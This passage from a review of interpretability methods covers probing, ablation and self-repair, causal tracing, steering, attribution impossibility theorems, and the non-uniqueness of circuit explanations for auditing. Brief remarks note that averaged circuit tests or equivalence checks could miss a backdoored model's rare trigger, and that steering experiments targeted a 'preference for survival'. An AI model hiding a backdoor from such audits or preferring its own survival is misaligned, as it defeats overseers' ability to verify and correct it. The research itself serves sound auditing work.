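A probe's score is the percentage of new examples that it classifies correctly from one layer's activations. A probe may score low because it is too simple, and a high score, as with layer 3 of the switch network, doesn't show that the network uses the information.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether the locations found by probing have any special influence on a behaviour. They started with an existing method for making a language model more truthful and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each selected head's output a vector based on the average difference between that head's activations for true and false answers. This made the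 model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

That result may not show that truthfulness sits in the selected heads, because the vectors come from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training without any restriction on the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched unrestricted training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

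The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own. The study covers only one model and one set of 817 questions, but one counterexample is enough to show that successfully editing a behaviour in one place doesn't establish that the behaviour is located there.

A feature that a probe can read at one layer may also be gone by the next. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. If two contributions have the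 same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. A researcher who finds a feature at layer 12 should probe the residual stream again at later layers before assuming that the rest of the network receives it.

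### Size of weight change

To score layers by weight change, researchers subtract one version of a network from another and calculate each layer's share of the total squared difference:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \theta^{A}_\ell - \theta^{B}_\ell \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert \theta^{A}_k - \theta^{B}_k \rVert^2},$$

where $\theta_\ell$ stands for all the weights in layer $\ell$. A share of zero supports a firm conclusion, which is that the layer computes the same function in both versions. A large share supports very little, because the outputs may hardly depend on the weights that changed.

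In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 64-layer language model to solve programming problems. One version was rewarded if its program passed the small tests, which a slow program could do. Another was rewarded only if its program passed every test, including large ones that slow programs fail. The two versions solved similar numbers of hard problems, but programs from the leniently trained version more often ran out of time or memory, while those from the strictly trained version more often gave wrong answers.

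The weight differences between the two versions were spread almost evenly over the layers. Only the first two layers had clearly less than an equal share of 1.56%. Zheng and colleagues then built hybrids by copying blocks of layers from one version into the other. Swapping layers 24–31, an eighth of the network, produced about half of the shift in time-outs, and swapping layers 16–47 produced all of it. The first 16 and last 16 layers contained nearly half of the weight difference but had almost no effect on time-outs.

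The hybrids with different cut-off points still solved 32.8% to 37.4% of the hard problems, so the shift was not just a side effect of damaging the model. The swaps therefore show that the middle layers carry the difference between these two versions, but not that training had to put it there. Zheng and colleagues suggest freezing layers or using LoRA adapters to test whether training could confine the change to fewer layers.

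### Removing one layer at a time

An ablation score is the amount of a behaviour that disappears when someone ablates a layer. Suppose that a network's behaviour depends on two layers. It always appears when both are intact and never when both are ablated. That leaves open what happens when only one is intact:

| | Either layer is enough | Both layers are needed | Each layer supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
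| Behaviour with one layer ablated | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ablation scores | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Shapley shares | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

In the first network, ablating each layer separately has no effect, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. In the second, each layer seems responsible for the whole behaviour. The two layers' scores add up to 0% in the first network and 200% in the second.

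The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, makes the scores add up to 100%. It restores the ablated layers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each layer adds. If $v(S)$ is the amount of behaviour when only the layers in $S$ are intact, layer 1's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

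If either layer is enough on its own, layer 1 adds 100% when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If both layers are needed, these figures swap, so layer 1's average over the two orders is 50% in both cases.

The Shapley shares are therefore identical for all three networks, although an engineer who wanted to remove the behaviour would have to treat them differently. Disabling one layer is enough if both are needed, but achieves nothing if either is enough. One more number recovers the distinction:

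$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

This interaction is −100% if either layer is enough, +100% if both are needed, and zero if each supplies half. Larger networks soon have too many combinations to test them all. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs of layers and about 4.3 billion subsets. Testing every pair would still miss a behaviour that any one of three layers could produce.

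Real networks are usually less extreme, but their layers interact, which is why the shortcut shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov measured did not add up to 100%. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers from GPT-2-Medium and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, or 17.0% in total. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%, so the single removals underestimated the joint damage.

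### Later layers can compensate for an ablation

A layer may also seem unimportant because another layer compensates when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers have responded.

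The total effect should normally be at least as large, because an ablation also removes information that later layers need. On most of the 1,209 factual prompts, and in most layers, it was smaller. McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to explain how this can happen. The first layer copies the input, a number $u$, into the output. The second layer adds $u$ only when that copy is missing.

Normally, then, the first layer supplies the whole answer. If someone ablates it, so that it writes 0, the second layer supplies $u$ and the output stays the same. Ablating the second layer doesn't change the output either. This is a version of the network in which either layer is enough, but it is harder to diagnose because the backup layer looks idle while the network is intact.

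When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18 in the language model, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The more the ablated layer had contributed, the more the later layers compensated. At layer 23, this relationship explained 92% of the variance.

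McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which counts against an earlier hypothesis that networks learn to keep backups because dropout blanks out random parts of them during training. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) confirmed the effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair makes up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, and the ablation improved the prediction.

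Perhaps 30% of the self-repair happened without any later layer changing its output. Before producing its output, a language model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains, including the other evidence for the correct token. The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing it with zeros could raise the correct token's score, although the head had been supporting that token.

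A small ablation score shows that the network can work without the layer, at least on the inputs tested. Because of self-repair, the intact network may still rely on that layer. A large score shows that the rest of the network needs suitable output from the layer, but not that the layer learned the behaviour. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer gave a layer new random weights, their classifiers failed even when training that layer had contributed almost nothing.

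### Swapping layers

Researchers also swap layers to find redundant ones that could be removed to make a model smaller. Garcia compared two methods that both appear to test whether two layers are equivalent. Replacement copies layer $j$'s weights over layer $i$'s, so layer $i$'s computation is lost and layer $j$'s runs twice. Interchange switches the two layers' positions, so both still run. Each test's score is how much the model's next-token probabilities change, and a low score suggests redundancy.

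Garcia used the scores to decide which layers to remove from two language models. The table compares them with a random choice, and with a common method that removes the layers that change their input least:

| Basis for choosing three layers | Removed from Qwen3-8B | Rise in perplexity | Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
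| Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |
| Smallest change to input | 7, 11, 17 | 20.3% | 2, 3, 5 | 489.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by their replacement scores did much more harm than choosing them at random. Choosing by interchange scores did the least harm. The 10.2% rise comes from restricting the choice to one cluster of layers. When Garcia spread the removals out, the rise was 15.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests picked entirely different layers, but removing either set did about the same damage. The random choice did no worse, so neither test had identified three especially dispensable layers. The scores were more useful when five layers were removed, since perplexity rose by about 85% under either test and by 142% for a random choice.

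A claim that a layer is redundant therefore needs to specify the test and the model. A low interchange score shows that the order of two layers hardly matters for the text tested. Such layers may be good candidates for removal, as they were in Qwen3-8B, but this still has to be checked by removing them and measuring the result.

### Tracing facts and editing them

Activation patching tests one step in a computation more precisely than removing a whole layer does. Causal tracing, a form of patching, looks for the layers that carry a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model called GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. Researchers then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, at one place at a time, and see how much of the probability returns:

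$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If patching some layer raised the probability to 50%, its tracing effect would be $0.499/0.922$, or 54%. The researchers usually patch several neighbouring layers together. A high tracing effect shows that the patched activations carry enough information to restore the answer in this noisy run.

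Developers of fact-editing methods had used such scores to decide which layer's weights to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and then tried to overwrite it at nine of the model's 28 layers, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They mainly used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one feed-forward matrix. If tracing found where a fact was stored, edits should have worked best at the layers with the highest tracing effects.

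Edits were not more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, success was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. On average it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variance, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

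The relationship was clearest in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points, and someone editing the model would have done better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer. The main result also held for a second dataset, a second model and another method of locating facts.

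Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a computation carries information about a fact, while an edit succeeds wherever a change can override that information. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The single-layer training experiments found something similar. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of location, as Wang and Veitch later showed with truthfulness.

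Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, but later results have mostly been similar. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing can place a single fact at different layers depending on the wording. The result was layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, and 18 or 14 for the Space Needle. These are a few chosen examples, but if a fact were stored in one layer, rephrasing the question shouldn't change the layer that tracing identifies.

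*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing scores with editing success across the layers of models that write by filling in masked words instead of always going from left to right. In LLaDA, the two measures rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working at layers where the tracing scores had already dropped. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so tracing errors do not explain the low correlation in Dream. Several measures can agree on a fact's location even when the fact can also be edited elsewhere.

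The 0.98 figure challenges Hase and colleagues less than it seems to, because it compares one group of layers with another, while their main analysis tests whether tracing adds any information once the edit layer is known. Tracing could identify a generally good region to edit without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

### Steering

Sinii and colleagues found their steering vectors by training. Another common recipe, contrastive activation addition, collects pairs of answers that do and don't show a behaviour and averages the difference in activations:

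$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\big), \qquad x'_\ell = x_\ell + \alpha\, \tilde v_\ell.$$

Here $\tilde v_\ell$ is $v_\ell$ rescaled to a standard length for that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the intervention. The layer's score is the resulting change in behaviour. A large change shows that activity along $v_\ell$ at this layer can influence the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

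Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four chat models for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a preference for survival. The best layers formed a narrow band within each model: layers 11–13 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 and 13–15 in Mistral, which each have 32 layers, and 17–19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. The bands were around 35–52% of the way through the first three models and 63–70% through Qwen2.5, so even the best relative depth did not carry over from one model family to another.

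The vectors' directions mattered as well as the layers. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

It is less clear that the bands show where the behaviours are. In Raj's scan, the same value of $\alpha$ can be a large disturbance at one layer and a small one at another, because both the vectors and the residual stream change in size with depth. The results may also depend on how the vectors are made. Raj's vectors were averaged, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained theirs and improved mathematical answers at most layers. The two studies tested different behaviours, so they are not directly comparable, but Wang and Veitch found the same contrast with truthfulness. Averaged vectors worked much better in selected places than in random ones, while optimised edits worked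 almost as well in random places. Raj's bands may be the layers where averaging happens to produce a good vector.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation between layers is one reason why effective steering often requires amplifying a feature far beyond its normal strength. If so, steering with a relevant feature could have only a weak effect because the next layer removes the added vector.

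### What attribution scores cannot determine

Better scoring formulas will not solve all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some simple questions about a model can't be answered with a large class of scores, including those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods. Their theorems concern scores for a network's inputs, such as pixels or a loan applicant's income, not its layers.

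Let $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j$ be the score of input $j$ when model $f$ processes example $x$, measured against a baseline distribution $\mu$ of other examples. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, $f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j)$, each input's score depends only on its own function:

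$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f^{(j)}, \mu_j, x_j).$$

Someone then uses the scores to decide how the output behaves when input $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value $x_j$. For example, would a higher income improve the applicant's chances or reduce them? The theorem needs two conditions:

- The input can take every value in some open interval that contains $[x_j - \delta,\ x_j + \delta]$, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling inside that larger interval but outside the smaller one.
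- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue the behaviour near $x_j$ in many different piecewise linear ways further out. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the scores can reliably beat random guessing. A person who ignores the scores and answers "reduces" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ when that answer is correct and $1 - p$ when the opposite is true, and these probabilities add up to 1. For any rule based on the scores, the worst-case probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1.

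When a model has only one input, completeness fixes that input's score at $f(x)$ minus the baseline average, regardless of the model's outputs between the baseline and the current input. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the current input is 1. One model outputs $x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls by 1 for every further unit of input. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current input, so both get a score of 1, even though a slight increase in the current input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

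The theorem does not apply if the user already knows that the model is linear, and it does not cover the gradient, which correctly shows the effect of a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times with the input changed, though two runs would be enough in the example.

The argument does not automatically apply to layer scores, because it needs inputs that can take more than a few values, and a layer in an ablation experiment is either intact or ablated. But Shapley shares for layers are complete in the same sense, and the two-layer example has the same flaw. Its shares add up correctly, yet networks that respond differently to an ablation get identical scores.

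*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result by a shorter argument, with a computer-checked proof. It concerns inputs that overlap so much that equally good models can differ in which one they rely on more. If one model relies more on input A and an equally good one relies more on input B, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave A and B unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The same reasoning would apply to layers if retraining could reverse their order of importance without changing how well the network performs.

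### When layer scores do predict an intervention

Despite these problems, layer scores can be useful, and they have worked best when they came from trying the intervention itself on the same model and similar inputs. Raj chose a layer and strength for each behaviour using one set of questions, fixed them, and then tested them on new questions. Over 109 choices, the average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the original questions and 12.4 on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Garcia's interchange scores also come from altering the model and observing its outputs, and in Qwen3-8B they identified layers that were fairly safe to remove.

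Scores can also help narrow the search to a region. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to study how models handle rules such as mathematical formulas. In three models, the formula and its description in words had their largest effects in early layers, while worked instances of the rule had theirs in middle layers. The paper's editing method changes both groups of layers.

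*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers chosen by tracing with a fixed choice of the last three layers in the model Gemma 3. Tracing improved the success rate of edits only from 94.77 to 95.22. A finer-grained measure of how well the edits generalised rose from 70.90 to 75.01, but a similarly fine-grained measure of whether they left other knowledge alone fell from 19.83 to 17.43. The last three layers are a weak standard of comparison because Hase and colleagues had already found that the last layer was an unusually poor place to edit. A comparison with the best fixed choice would have been needed to show that tracing itself was useful.

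The predictions become less reliable the more the new use differs from the original measurement. Raj's strong results came from questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely, steering still made them more or less flattering as intended. Steering towards refusal, however, slightly lowered the average refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

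## Does a network have one correct internal explanation?

Layer scores measure how much each layer matters. A full explanation of a behaviour must also give the algorithm, the steps that the relevant parts of the network carry out. Researchers accept an explanation when it passes certain tests, such as whether the chosen parts still produce the behaviour when run on their own. The explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can narrow it down to a single value under the stated assumptions.

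Someone who only wants to fix a fault may not care whether other explanations would pass the same tests. An auditor often has the harder task of ruling out particular influences on a model's decisions. Suppose a lender shows an auditor a circuit that reproduces its model's loan decisions from income and debt alone. If a different circuit passes the same tests and uses the applicant's postcode, the auditor can't conclude that the postcode has no influence.

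*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network's input is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both predict every output correctly, and they are the same size, so preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help. But if someone forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both parts. The number of acceptable explanations therefore depends on how demanding the tests are.

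### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. Like the switch network in the first section, it outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.

They first looked for where the network computes its answer, then for the algorithm it uses. They tested every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still gave the right answer every time, called perfect circuits. For each circuit, they worked from the inputs towards the output and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that each unit could be computing. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

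They then searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm. One formula for XOR is "at least one switch is on, and not both", and there are 56 formulas with up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT. For a given formula, they looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied those units' activations from one run into another and checked that the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas and found 159 ways of matching them to units that passed every test, including several for each formula.

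A second network trained on XOR shows one source of the ambiguity. One of its units is most active when both switches are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Anyone interpreting this unit as a logic gate has to choose a cut-off. Activity above a low cut-off means "not both on", and activity above a high cut-off means "both off". A neighbouring unit has the same three levels. One circuit containing these units had 24 interpretations. In 12 of them, the first unit means "not both on" and its neighbour means "both off", and in the other 12 the meanings are swapped.

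This kind of disagreement is not very serious, because a more exact description, that the unit's activity falls as more switches are turned on, needs no cut-off. Similarly, four of the 56 formulas fitted this network, but the two simplest use the same units and differ only in which level of activity counts as 1. Other disagreements are about substance. For example, the step "at least one switch is on" could be placed in either of two units.

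The number of explanations rose steeply as Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median went from 38 to 910,000 when they searched for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of units. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

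Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the counts, though only up to about four functions. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

An XOR network has only four inputs, apart from random noise, so researchers have few chances to tell explanations apart by testing. They can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that could be used to build rival explanations.

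### Many circuits for one task in language models

In a language model, a circuit is usually a set of edges. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward network to a later one. The standard test case is a task called indirect object identification. If a prompt introduces John and Mary and then breaks off at "John gave the drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

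Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Their edges were also distributed differently across the layers, especially in the middle of the model. Twenty searches produced circuits with a total of 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which were in all twenty circuits. On eight other tasks, the overlap between two circuits was between 5% and 11%.

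Chen and colleagues argue that this should be expected in large networks. Each possible answer's score is roughly a sum of many small contributions from different edges, and many different subsets of edges add up to nearly the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

It was hard to establish that the circuits shared even a core set of edges. Three edges alone gave 86.7% accuracy, and searches that excluded them found no good circuit for the whole task. But when the researchers split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, they found circuits that worked for each group without the three edges. Removing any one of the three from the intact model left accuracy above 99%.

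When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The first two circuits are therefore not independent mechanisms that can each do the task if the other fails. Either the few edges they share matter a great deal, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit when the first is gone.

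### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They ran the task on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each model in each of these five conditions, for a total of 75.

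The circuits differed between bands, but the edges unique to one band also helped substantially with the other conditions. Average overlap between circuits ranged from about 37% in the largest model to 79% in the smallest, and circuits for rare words were usually bigger. To test whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band and added them to the edges that all five conditions shared. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81–97% as large as the improvement on the band the edges came from.

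Edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. In the same models, the researchers also copied activations from a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. The output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects gave similar results.

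Repeating the extraction for the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three repeats, yet the circuits performed equally well on one another's test data. Much of the apparent specialisation was therefore noise from the extraction method.

These tests can also detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall it from a memorised table after another. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

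The study also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look more complete than they are. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the extraction method rejected. For the set of connections shared by all conditions, this practice raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Alternatives are more common when the model is unsure

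Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The model answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in the feed-forward layers and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

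The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Among questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Non-overlapping alternatives were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, which Yavuz measured as the gap between the scores of the two answers. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, compared with 4 of 13 cases with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming.

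If the model scores the right answer only slightly above the next one, a small change in the scores is enough to change its answer, and many different small sets of neurons can cause that change. Finding several such sets shows that the answer can be disturbed in several ways, but it doesn't show that the model has several ways of reaching it.

A group of neurons can pass the usual checks without having the role it seems to have. In a separate experiment on a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and replacing their values with those from a question about another country changed almost nothing. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, which showed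 no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

### What two competent auditors would report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether a circuit could serve as evidence of that logic, given that two competent analysts might choose different settings. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary, and varied seven choices, including the method for scoring edges, the values that replace removed edges, and the measure of success. Every option came from a published implementation.

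That gave 15,840 possible analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes accepting a statement as evidence only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, with stricter versions requiring 90% or 95%.

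The disagreement rate was still 59.4% when the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, was held fixed. But much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Unsurprisingly, the 10 strongest edges are in different layers from most of the 10,000 strongest. All the circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement.

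When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers in the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time. The analyses therefore found something real about the layers, but an auditor who repeated one with different settings would still have had roughly a one in four chance of naming a different part of the network. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rates could be quite different for other models or tasks.

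### Are the rival circuits one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues give a reassuring answer to the problem of many circuits. If the circuits do the same thing, they are samples from a set of interchangeable descriptions, and it doesn't matter much which one an analyst finds.

Mahale disputes this, because the GPT-2 circuits tended to succeed on different examples. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.015 for the smallest circuits, but these got only about half the examples right, so they were poor explanations to begin with. The larger circuits provide stronger evidence. Their accuracy reached 95% while kappa stayed below 0.05, so their few errors were mostly on different examples.

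In the copying experiments, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong in 78–93% of cases for all but the smallest model. This doesn't establish that they share a single mechanism, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would match in this way on 82% of examples by chance. The stronger evidence for a single mechanism is that edges and activations could be exchanged between conditions with little loss.

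An auditor who wants to know how a model usually copies words could reasonably accept any of these circuits, but their agreement on ordinary prompts would not rule out a rare behaviour. The main test for specialised edges could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Because it averages over prompts, it would miss a response to a trigger phrase that appears in one prompt in a million.

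### Comparing families of explanations

A single explanation can fit many circuits, so another approach compares whole families of circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also propose a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without identifying it.

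They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map can convert one set into the other with less error. If $p$ is the fraction of comparisons in which the original is closer, the score is

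$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

If the models share an algorithm, the original should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the original is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs that mixed sorting and counting scored 0.01. On the task with John and Mary, pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, depending on the family, while pairs of a GPT-2 model and a Pythia model averaged 0.13. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. If a small model were equivalent to a large one, an auditor could study the small one instead.

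The method has two weaknesses as a way of ruling things out. It requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and Chen and colleagues showed that different searches can find different circuits in the same model. It also compares activations only on a chosen set of inputs (200 sentences for the GPT-2 and Pythia models), so a model with a backdoor could look equivalent to a clean one if none of the sentences contained the trigger.

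Sun and Toneva also prove that the distance between two explanations is at most

$$\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how different the models' activations are, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the networks that fit each explanation can differ among themselves. A very general explanation, such as "the model picks the name that occurs once", fits many different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar activations guarantee little. Explanations that are short enough to be easy to understand may therefore be the least useful for showing that two models work in the same way.

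Even when several explanations pass the tests, they can support a firm conclusion if they all imply it. For example, if no circuit that passes the tests uses an applicant's postcode, an auditor can conclude that the network doesn't use it without knowing which circuit is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the tests can't distinguish. An analyst would then write "either pathway is enough" instead of choosing one.

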